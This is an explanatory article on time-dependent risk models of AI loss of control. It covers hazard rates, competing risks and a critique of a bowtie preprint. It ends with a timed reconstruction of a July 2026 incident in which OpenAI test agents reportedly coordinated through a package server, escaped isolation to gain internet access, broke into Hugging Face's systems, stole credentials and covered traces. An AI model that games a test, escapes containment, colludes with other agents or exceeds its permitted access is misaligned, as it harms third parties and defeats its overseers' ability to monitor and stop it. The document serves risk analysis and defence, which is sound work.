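# Dynamic and time-dependent risk models of AI loss of control

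## Why timing matters when control is lost in stages

Dynamic risk models of AI loss of control are mathematical models of how an AI system could escape human control step by step, and how quickly those steps could happen compared with how quickly people could respond. Their methods come mostly from nuclear safety and from the statistics of machine failure and survival. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a coding agent might copy itself to servers its operators cannot reach and keep running after they close its account.

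*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews existing definitions of loss of control and reports that they differ along several axes, with some authors grading the loss by its severity and persistence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a lower threshold, under which control fails once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

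*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes a time limit in its definition of loss of control. It studies a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose coding agents work on the company's own software. The company loses control when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes "within the time window required to prevent serious organisational or societal harms". Under this definition, a working stop button is not enough, because someone also has to press it in time. One unsafe action the analysis identifies is a kill command that arrives after the agent has already produced harmful output. Two of the causes it gives are a slow decision procedure and a warning that sits in a queue, neither of which involves a broken part. The company's monitoring also runs after a work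 session has ended, so a risk score may reach the human reviewer when the code is already in the product.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) categorizes the same kind of failure as a potentially safe control action that comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them. All of these cases involve the *intervention window*, the time between when people could first notice a problem and when acting no longer helps. If a log shows a stolen password in use at nine o'clock and the agent is beyond human control by noon, the window is three hours, even if nobody reads the log.

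### Fault trees, event trees and the clock

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) means listing accident sequences and estimating the probability and severity of each. For a nuclear plant, an analyst lists the ways the core could lose its cooling, then estimates how often each would occur and how much radiation it would release. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide the equivalent work for AI into building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm. They argue that neither is much use alone, because analysts need scenarios to avoid missing parts of the risk and estimates to weigh trade-offs.

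A *fault tree* is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Suppose the event is "an agent sends confidential files out of the company", and it requires both that a network filter lets the traffic through and that a monitor misses it. If the filter fails one time in ten and the monitor, independently, fails one time in five, the event has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Some fault trees include a gate that requires its inputs to occur in a set order, but the order alone does not determine how much time passes between them.

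An *event tree* starts with an initial event, then branches on whether each safeguard in turn succeeds or fails. For an unauthorised login, the first branch might be whether the monitor flags it, and the next whether an operator revokes the access. If the monitor flags 80% of such logins and revocation fails 10% of the time, the path "flagged but still active" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%.

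Conventional event trees do take account of time, as Nathan Siu points out in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, a discussion paper for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts who build them work out how fast a fire grows, or how long a crew has to restore electricity, and then reduce the answer to a success criterion, such as whether a pump started soon enough. A dynamic assessment instead models the system's behaviour over time explicitly. Siu adds that such a model need not be complicated, and that more detail does not guarantee more accuracy. When he wrote the paper, he knew of no current decision about a US plant that relied on the dynamic tools then under development.

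His paper also describes a case in which timing may have made the difference. Two nuclear plants outside the United States lost external power to high winds before a storm flood reached them. At one, the power failed well before the flooding, and the shutdown seems to have gone smoothly. At the other, the power failure and the flooding came at about the same time, and the response drew on national resources. A tree with forks for "external power fails" and "site floods" would put both plants on the same branch. The comparison is only suggestive, because one plant had a gas reactor and the other a pressurised water reactor. Siu offers the role of timing as a reasonable hypothesis.

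Carlucci and colleagues make a different objection, that fault and event trees trace accidents to failing parts and need an identifiable trigger. A gradual loss of control may have no such trigger. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an account in which control is lost through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from decisions. Adding timing to a model does not answer this objection, because a model that divides the path to loss into stages still needs events that mark the move from one stage to the next. Such a model therefore suits an agent that breaks out of its permitted environment better than a society that slowly stops making its own decisions.

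### Four states and five invented rates

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company runs AI agents on its own network, and an analyst models the possible course of an escape as four *states*, or stages of escalation. In the *contained* state, the agents have only the access the company gave them. In *foothold*, an agent has some access that nobody gave it, such as a valid password for a second server. In *spread*, it controls resources in several places. In *lost*, people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Lost is an *absorbing state*, which means that the process never leaves it after entering it. From foothold or spread, the company can still bring the agent back to contained.

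| From | To | Rate per day | Average wait if this were the only exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | Foothold | 0.01 | 100 days |
| Foothold | Spread | 0.2 | 5 days |
| Foothold | Contained (recovery) | 0.5 | 2 days |
| Spread | Lost | 0.1 | 10 days |
| Spread | Contained (recovery) | 0.3 | 3.3 days |

Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons why real rates do not exist: no established scheme breaks the path to loss of control into measurable steps, history contains no catastrophic case from which to take a base rate, and tests of how inclined AI models are to misbehave are still too immature to use in a calculation. Existing experiments do not supply the rates either. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, in models available up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They state that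 this phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The invented rates therefore illustrate the arithmetic but do not indicate how dangerous any actual system is.

Each rate in the table is a *hazard*: the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. A contained system with a hazard of 0.01 per day has about a 1% chance of a new foothold tomorrow, and if tomorrow passes quietly, about a 1% chance the day after. For larger rates the daily chance falls short of the rate. With a constant hazard $h$, the chance that the event happens within a time $t$ is

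$$1 - e^{-ht},$$

which for a rate of 0.5 and a single day gives 39%. The rate applies afresh in every instant, but only to cases in which the event is still to come, and over the course of a day there are fewer and fewer of those.

Constant hazards are a strong assumption. They imply that a ten-day-old foothold is no more likely to spread in the next hour than one that began this morning, which is hard to believe if the agent has spent those ten days exploring the network. But they keep the calculations that follow short enough to check by hand.

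### The race between escalation and recovery

An agent can leave the foothold stage through spread or recovery, and whichever happens first prevents the other. Statisticians call such events *competing risks*. For example, a patient who dies of a stroke can no longer die of cancer. Likewise, an agent that has lost its stolen password can no longer use it to reach a third server.

Write $\lambda$ for the escalation rate and $\mu$ for the recovery rate. In a very short slice of time $dt$, escalation happens with probability $\lambda\,dt$ and recovery with probability $\mu\,dt$; the chance of both in the same slice is negligible. Given that the foothold ends in this slice, then, escalation ended it with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$. Because both rates are constant, the fraction is the same in every slice, so it does not matter when the end comes. The integral confirms this. The foothold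 is still open at time $t$ with probability $e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}$, and adding up the chance of escalation over all times gives

$$P(\text{escalation first}) = \int_0^\infty \lambda\, e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

For the foothold stage this is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. If the company doubles its recovery rate to 1 per day, the chance falls to 0.2/1.2, or 17%. That is a drop of less than half, because the recovery rate is only part of the denominator.

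The same formula follows from an equation that Siu gives for power failures at nuclear plants. The equation compares the time a crew needs to restore electricity with the time available before it is too late, for example because the batteries run down. Siu notes that a typical assessment treats the time needed as random but the time available as fixed. In the AI example, that shortcut would understate the risk. Escalation on its own would take five days on average. If it always took exactly five days, recovery at 0.5 per day would come too late in only $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, of cases. If the time available varies around the same average, the figure rises to 29%, because a fair number of escalations come within hours.

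The race also determines the *holding time*, which is how long the process stays in a state before it moves to another. Foothold ends at a combined rate of 0.7 per day, so it lasts 1/0.7 days on average, or about 34 hours. With constant hazards, this average is the same for footholds that escalate and footholds that end in recovery. An analyst who estimates the rates from incident records, using only the footholds that escalated, will find an average wait of 34 hours and may conclude that escalation takes that long, even though it would take five days on average without intervention. The slow escalations are missing from these records because responders ended those footholds before they could escalate.

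Those missing cases are *censored*, meaning that observation ended before the event happened, so the analyst has only a lower bound on its time. If responders close a foothold after two days, the analyst knows only that escalation would have taken more than two days. To correct for this, the analyst can divide the number of escalations by the total duration of all footholds, including the closed ones. In the example, about 29 of 100 footholds escalate, and all 100 together last about 143 days. Dividing 29 by 143 gives the true rate of 0.2 per day. This works only if the time of recovery is unrelated to how close the agent was to escalating, so it fails when responders deal with the most alarming cases first.

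### The same 29% at three speeds

An event tree for the example would have two forks. At foothold, the branch towards spread has a probability of 29%. At spread, the race formula gives the branch towards lost a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 7% that a foothold leads to loss before recovery. These figures are correct, but the tree shows only the 29% and omits the rates of 0.2 and 0.5 used to calculate it, and many other pairs of rates produce the same 29%.

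The difference shows as soon as something in the response takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose that recovery cannot begin until one day after the foothold, because the monitor's reports reach the security team once a day. During that day only escalation can happen, and afterwards the race runs as before. A foothold survives a delay of $d$ days without escalating with probability $e^{-\lambda d}$, so the chance of escalation becomes

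$$1 - e^{-\lambda d}\,\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

| Escalation rate per day | Recovery rate per day | Chance of escalation without delay | Average holding time without delay | Chance of escalation with a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 29% | 14 days | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% | 34 hours | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 29% | 3.4 hours | 90% |

The three rows share one event tree. A daily report is nearly as good as an instant alarm for the slow process, but nearly worthless for the fast one. An analyst could draw a new tree with 90% at the fork, but would first have to calculate that figure from the rates.

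A model that keeps the rates can be used to estimate how likely loss of control is by a given date. The tree's 7% is the probability for each foothold. Converting it to a probability for the next three months requires the rate at which footholds arise and the time each takes to run its course.

If people could first notice the agent at the start of foothold, the intervention window would average 3.9 days in an episode that goes straight from foothold through spread to lost. This is the sum of the average holding times in foothold and spread. An estimate based on the two escalation rates alone would be 15 days.

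In the example, a one-hour delay before recovery can begin adds about 0.15 percentage points to the 7% if it comes at the start of the foothold stage, and about 0.09 points if it comes at the start of the spread stage. A company that can remove only one of these delays should therefore remove the earlier one.

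## A static bowtie model of losing control of AI

A static model starts with probabilities, whereas the four-state example derived them from rates. One common form is the *bowtie diagram*, which joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event. The left side shows the threats that could cause the event, each with its own barriers, and the right side shows the possible consequences, with barriers that limit the damage. Oil, chemical and aviation companies use bowties mostly as pictures, without numbers. Touzet and colleagues sketched one for a human losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Its barriers include limits on computing power on the left and internationally coordinated shutdown on the right.

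A preprint posted in June 2026 puts numbers on such a diagram. It estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control over advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. An appendix lists all the inputs, so a reader can redo most of the calculation by hand.

### Multiplying along a path, adding across threats

The central event is "loss of human control over advanced AI with autonomous strategic agency". Each of the six threats has a base probability, which is the chance that it arises before any barrier acts, and two or three preventive barriers. Each barrier has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. The model multiplies a threat's base probability by the failure probabilities of all its barriers, then adds up the results for the six threats:

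$$P(\text{central event}) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} b_i \prod_j f_{ij},$$

where $b_i$ is the base probability of threat $i$ and $f_{ij}$ is the failure probability of its barrier $j$.

One path to loss of control is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. Its base probability in the preprint is 20%. The barriers are training the system to accept correction (failure probability 0.6), inspecting its internal workings and monitoring it (0.5), and using alignment techniques that should keep working as systems become more capable (0.45). All three fail in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 13.5%, of cases, so this path contributes 0.20 × 0.135, or 2.7%, to the total.

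| Threat | Base probability | Barrier failure probabilities | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 | 2.7% |
| Irreversible lock-in of values | 12% | 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Subverted off-switch | 14% | 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 0.45 × 0.55 | 2.5% |

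The unrounded contributions add up to 12.4%. The published figure is slightly higher because the ranges for several threats extend further upwards than downwards. Adding the contributions assumes that no two paths lead to loss of control in the same future, but the total would only fall to 11.8% if the six paths were independent and could coincide.

The inputs come from books, reports, surveys and web pages, and the appendix often notes that a source gives no direct figure and that the value is inferred. One source for the failure rate of containment is a page about a game in which a person playing an AI tries to talk a guard into releasing it. The 18% for power-seeking rests partly on a survey in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. The preprint reports that its result agrees with expert estimates, including the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and Joseph Carlsmith's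 figure of more than 10% for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Ord and Carlsmith were already sources for the inputs, so the agreement is not an independent check. Their figures are also for a catastrophe, which is a narrower event than loss of control.

### What the 1,000 runs vary

*Monte Carlo simulation* means running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs to see how the results are distributed. Here the draws represent uncertainty about the inputs. Each input has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and every run draws a new number between those limits, most often near the most likely one. For example, the failure probability of correction training varies between 0.5 and 0.7. Each run calculates a single probability of loss of control, typically close to 13%, and doesn't simulate an escape. The preprint is therefore wrong to say that the barriers avoid loss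 of control in about 87% of simulations.

The interval is narrow because the runs draw the inputs independently. A run with a high value for one barrier will often have a low value for another, so the deviations largely cancel over 23 inputs. Errors of judgement about AI need not cancel, since someone who overrates monitoring may well overrate alignment techniques too. If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide. The result ranges from 4.3% with every input at its most favourable value to 30.1% with every input at its least favourable.

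The interval's width also depends on the choice of ranges. All 17 preventive barriers, from sandboxing to international governance, have the same range of ten percentage points either side of the central value. Using five points would have narrowed the interval without adding any knowledge about AI. More runs would not add knowledge either, because they only reduce the random noise in the interval's end points. The preprint contrasts its narrow interval with the 10% to 80% range that it cites from Gladstone AI, a firm that assessed AI risk for the US State Department, and interprets the difference as consistency. But the wider range includes disagreement between people, which the model removed by fixing narrow ranges and drawing from them independently.

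The sensitivity analysis shows the same effect. Moving all six base probabilities to the bottom of their ranges lowers the result to 8.2%, and moving them to the top raises it to 17.9%. Both values lie outside the 90% interval, although only six of the 23 inputs have changed. Among the barriers, alignment techniques have the largest reported effect, changing the result to 11.5% or 14.1%. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each change it by about 5–6% of its value, and access controls by about 4%.

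This ranking depends on which barriers the preprint groups together. Alignment techniques matter more than access controls partly because they appear on three paths and access controls on only one. Controls on computing power and model size also appear on three paths, but the preprint does not vary them as a group. Varying them together would change the result by about 11.5% by the same arithmetic, slightly more than the 10.5% for alignment techniques. A policymaker who set priorities by the published ranking would therefore miss the barrier with the largest effect in the model.

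### The severity score

The right-hand side of the bowtie has six consequences with severities from 7 to 10: infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown, resource shortages, lock-in of non-human values, human marginalisation or extinction, and cascading global failures. Each consequence has two or three mitigating barriers. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 90% interval from 1.75 to 1.96, and describes this as the severity given that control has already been lost.

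The inputs contradict that description. The three barriers against marginalisation or extinction all fail with probability 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 23%. At a severity of 10, this consequence alone adds 2.3 points. The six consequences add up to 14.1, which is above the scale's maximum because the model lets several consequences follow from one loss of control. The preprint's formula then multiplies this sum by the probability of the central event, 0.128, to give the published score of 1.8. The score therefore averages over all futures, including the large majority in which people keep control. It does not support the preprint's conclusion that the barriers would keep average outcomes low to moderate after a loss of control.

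### What multiplication leaves out

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if each barrier is equally likely to fail whether or not the others have failed. This is doubtful for deceptive alignment, because a system that can fool its trainers can probably fool its monitors too. With the same three failure probabilities, all the barriers could fail together in as many as 45% of cases, if the two weaker ones always failed whenever the strongest did. The path would then contribute 9% instead of 2.7%. If failures overlapped this fully on every path, the total would be 38%. At the other extreme, if the barriers on each path never all failed at once, the total would be zero. The preprint's total of 12.8% depends on assuming independence, and the preprint acknowledges that it may underestimate correlated failures.

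Carlucci and colleagues describe how separate barriers can weaken together without any deception. In their generic AI company, one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the code review and the alert thresholds. Over months, pressure to be productive and fatigue from false alarms could loosen all three. A new model could also make the monitoring outdated overnight, because its settings were tuned to the old model. They derived these patterns from public documents and have not confirmed that the patterns occur in practice.

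The model also leaves out the order of events, since a product is the same whatever the order of its factors. A deceptive system might accumulate resources and then disable its off-switch. That single accident would involve three of the six threats, but the model treats them as mutually exclusive.

The bowtie model also leaves out speed, as does the event tree for the four-state example. A monitor that takes a minute to catch half of all cases and one that takes a month would both have a failure probability of 0.5. The model also doesn't show how the risk behind its 12.8% result for 2070 is distributed over time. Spread evenly, the risk would be about 0.3% a year, but the model would give the same result if almost all of it fell in the next decade.

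A probability of failure on demand applies to a single demand, and in the model each barrier faces only one in more than 40 years. On the self-improvement path, the probability that all three barriers fail together is 10.8%. If the threat arose on ten independent occasions, the chance of all three failing together on at least one of them would be 68%. Repetition can also help the defenders, because a monitor that misses half of all suspicious actions misses five in a row only 3% of the time.

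The diagram runs from left to right with no arrow back, so it doesn't show recovery. One mitigating barrier is a global emergency shutdown, which works 30% of the time. But people who can still shut a system down have not yet lost control of it. The central event therefore includes some situations that the four-state example would class as "spread", from which a return to "contained" is still possible.

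### Why analysts still use static models

Those weaknesses are easy to find because the model is simple. With the appendix and a calculator, a reader can discover that the severity score has the wrong label or that the sensitivity analysis omits a group of barriers. The preprint's calculations were done in a spreadsheet and checked with a short program. A static model can also draw attention to the weakest step on a path, even when its total is unreliable. Touzet and colleagues warn that people may give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

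Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, considered time-dependent models but chose a static *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events in which each event's probability can depend on the events that lead to it. They argue that models representing the time to failure and repair need many states and parameters that analysts can rarely observe. To test whether a reviewer could audit the network's inputs, they sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert after falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of incident data.

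Their method multiplies how often someone starts a harmful sequence by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it causes. For cyberattacks, the expected harm per year is

$$N \times a \times \prod_i p_i \times H,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the attempts each makes per year, $p_i$ the probability of success at step $i$, and $H$ the damage from a successful attack. Analysts first estimate these quantities without AI. Experts then judge how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on a standard test.

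As an invented example, suppose ten groups each make two attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so it has a 2% chance of success overall. At $50 million per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year, and the chance of at least one success is 33%. If AI tools let each group make six attempts a year, the expected damage triples to $60 million and the chance of at least one success rises to 70%. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to a set of attack scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companion paper found AI increases risk across attack types, in some scenarios through new capabilities and in others through more attempts or lower barriers to entry.

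The method partly avoids two of the bowtie's problems. Experts estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have succeeded, so they can allow for defences that an earlier failure has weakened. Each Monte Carlo run also takes all its inputs from a single expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together and the final interval reflects the disagreement between experts. But the method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, concede that most current models treat their parameters as independent and that this is "rarely justified". Accounting for dependence between parameters is laborious, since ten parameters form 45 pairs and the bowtie's 23 would form 253.

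The method is largely untested for loss of control. Murray and colleagues think it applies, but their detailed work is on cyberattacks, and they note that loss of control has no baseline without AI from which to measure an increase. They do not claim that the method applies to risks that build up through cascading effects over time.

This method represents time through the number of attempts per year and the one-year horizon. It can account for repeated chances and the extra attempts that faster tools allow, both of which the bowtie leaves out. It does not represent how long an attempt takes or when the defenders respond, unless an expert has already included those in a step's probability. For example, the formula uses the same number of attempts for an agent that makes a hundred over a year and one that makes a hundred in an afternoon, although only the slower agent gives the defenders time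 to learn from the early attempts. A standard Bayesian network also cannot directly represent a loop, such as an agent that gains a foothold, loses it and tries again.

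## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a timed sequence

An incident in July 2026 shows how long each stage of one real escalation took. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but hundreds of them coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its production systems.

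The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the solutions. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's invitation and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July and does not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the times of OpenAI's alerts and decisions come only from OpenAI's August technical report. All times below are in UTC, and the intervals are calculated from the published times.

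### Warnings before the restart

OpenAI's agents installed software from an internal package server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access.

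On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The run continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

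OpenAI reports that during the repair, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Its responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. An alert had reached people who understood part of the problem, but the repair was made without using that knowledge.

Agents had internet access again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. In the spring, 36 days passed between the first file an agent is known to have written to the server and the first internet access through it. The two periods are not closely comparable, since the tasks and models differed. But OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the July attack had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Rebuilding the server did not undo what the model had learned.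 The four-state example returns the process to "contained" with its original hazard, so it would miss a faster second escape of this kind.

### From internet access to disconnection

The earliest action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 02:28 on 9 July, according to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face reconstructed the sequence from logs on an outside server that the agents used as a base, and the recovered actions begin there. The 02:28 action was neither the agents' first step nor the start of the break-in.

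The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran a command on those systems at 16:07. An analyst could reasonably use either time as the moment of entry. In the table, each time marks the start of a separate state because reading data and running commands give an attacker different powers.

| State and starting time | Holding time | Available signals | Who could have acted | What they did |
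|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents control OpenAI's package server, 26 June 20:15 | About 9 days | Alert on 27 June; outage late on 4 July | OpenAI | Let the run continue after the first alert; took the server offline on 5 July |
| Contained after the repair, 5 July | About 2 days | Three failed requests to outside addresses on 6 July | OpenAI | Rebuilt the server; resumed tests on 7 July |
| Agents have internet access, 8 July 00:06 | 3 days 5 hours | Outbound traffic; messages between agents from 16:01 on 8 July | OpenAI | No known response |
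| Agents can read internal Hugging Face data, 11 July 04:38 | 11 hours 29 minutes | Hugging Face's security logs; agents' messages | Both companies | No known response |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July 16:07 | At most 46 hours | Alerts from several Hugging Face security tools | Both companies | Hugging Face cut network access on 13 July |
| Hugging Face disconnected, OpenAI's systems still exposed, 13 July | About 6 days | Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July; OpenAI's alert on 19 July | OpenAI | Began stopping the tests on 19 July at 17:37 |

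The length of the intervention window depends on what counts as the first usable warning. OpenAI had about two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first access to Hugging Face's data, or just over three days if the window starts with the renewed internet access on 8 July. The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems less than half a day after the first data access. The early warnings, which left the most time to intervene, were also the hardest to interpret.

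In the four-state example, the incident reached "spread" but not "lost". Both companies could still stop the agents on their own systems once they knew what was happening, so this was not a loss of control as the Singapore Consensus defines it. The time-limited definition by Carlucci and colleagues could cover the weekend of the break-in, depending on how serious one judges the harm. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and no other customer content.

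The boundaries between states are also less exact than the minute-level timestamps suggest. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), states that the agents had full administrative rights on the outside server from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed time for what appears to be the same step is 11:34. If a model used this step as a boundary, its holding times would differ by about seven and a half hours depending on which company's records it used.

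### About 17,600 actions in five days

noze also gives the number of recovered actions on each day. The counts add up to 17,613, which matches the total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay of the attack.

| Day | Recovered actions | Average per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 | Setting up a base outside OpenAI |
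| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Entering and spreading through production systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data and covering traces |

On 11 July the agents took an action every 11 seconds on average, but the day before had been the quietest full day of the attack. An alarm triggered by activity volume would therefore have been least likely to sound just before the break-in, when a response would have been most useful.

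METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, so the fall that day does not show that defenders were gaining ground. An attack can weaken because a test run ends, even if nobody has noticed the attack. The race between escalation and recovery in the four-state example does not include this kind of ending. An analyst who recorded every ending as a recovery would credit the defenders with some they did not cause.

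Hugging Face's counts also cover only part of what the agents did, because they include only actions recovered from the logs of a single outside server. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The 17,613 recorded actions were not all separate attempts to break in, since one attempt could involve many actions and many actions were searches or file transfers.

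### Four delays in the response

A response can be late for four reasons, each needing a different remedy. Monitoring may take time to produce a *signal*, and a *person* may take time to notice it. *Containment*, or stopping the activity, may take longer still. *Attribution*, or finding out whose agents are responsible, may also be delayed.

| Starting event | Signal | Person noticing | Containment | Attribution |
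|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of OpenAI's package server, 26 June 20:15 | 27 June, 4 to 28 hours later | After the alert, hour unknown | 5 July, about 8 days after the alert | Traced to the test when responders investigated the alert |
| Agents obtain Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July 04:38 | During the attack, hour unknown | By 13 July | 13 July, at most 58 hours after the starting event | 20 July, 9 days after the starting event |
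| Agents regain control of OpenAI's package server, 13 July 08:46 | 19 July 12:03, 6 days later | Within 5 hours 34 minutes of the alert | From 19 July 17:37 | Traced to the test on 19 July and to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July |

The time to an alert varied widely even within one company. In June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a day after agents took control of the package server. In July, it took six days. The July alert concerned new activity on 19 July by agents that had used material left behind by the earlier attack. If those agents had not become active, the delay could have been longer. A model that gives the monitoring system a single average delay would hide how the delay depends on what the agents do.

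At Hugging Face, the main delay came after the first signals. According to noze, several security tools produced alerts during the attack, but the company did not connect them or raise their priority in time. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut the agents' access on the Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI-based system eventually flagged the compromise by correlating signals. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay, although the disclosure does not say so or give the hour of detection.

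On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the first test runs five and a half hours after an alert. Much of the escalation inside its own systems happened during that time. By 14:43, agents were reading stored passwords and keys, and they obtained 956 of them. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved its test task in the intended way.

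The five-and-a-half-hour figure measures only the beginning of containment. Responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs that day. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the model family behind most of the attack, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Containment took less than six hours or about ten days, depending on which event an analyst treats as its end.

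The eight-day delay after the June alert had another cause. People had looked at the evidence and decided to let the run continue, so a faster alert would not have helped. OpenAI has since adopted a procedure under which it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

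OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, a one-hour response would have been fast enough to prevent it. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover the planned improvements. A one-hour response would have been too slow if the first alert had come when Hugging Face's data began to leak, because 26 minutes later agents had posted working credentials from Hugging Face's systems on their message board, where other agents could use them.

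### Why attribution took until 20 July

Hugging Face could protect its own systems without knowing who was attacking them, but it could not stop the agents at their source. When it disclosed the incident on 16 July, it still didn't know which AI model was involved. OpenAI could have stopped the agents by ending the tests, but it didn't know they were responsible until three days after the disclosure.

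OpenAI did contact Hugging Face in that period, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July, which is preferable because the report is the more detailed first-hand account.

The connection emerged on 20 July from a routine request. While investigating its own alert, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack on its systems. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Each company needed the other's evidence to make sense of its own. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day.

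Attribution thus came more than two days after OpenAI made contact about its own data, and a day after OpenAI had started to stop the tests for a different reason. It did little to speed up the first containment. It mattered more afterward, because once OpenAI knew that the agents had attacked another company, it shut down the models involved. In a model of an attack still under way, attribution should change the rate at which the source is stopped, but the victim can recover without it.

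### The Australian government portal

OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident with an Australian government portal, where the dates are much further apart. The incident reportedly took place on 18 June, OpenAI detected it 54 days later on 11 August, and the government learned of it after another 30 days, on 10 September, for a total delay of 84 days.

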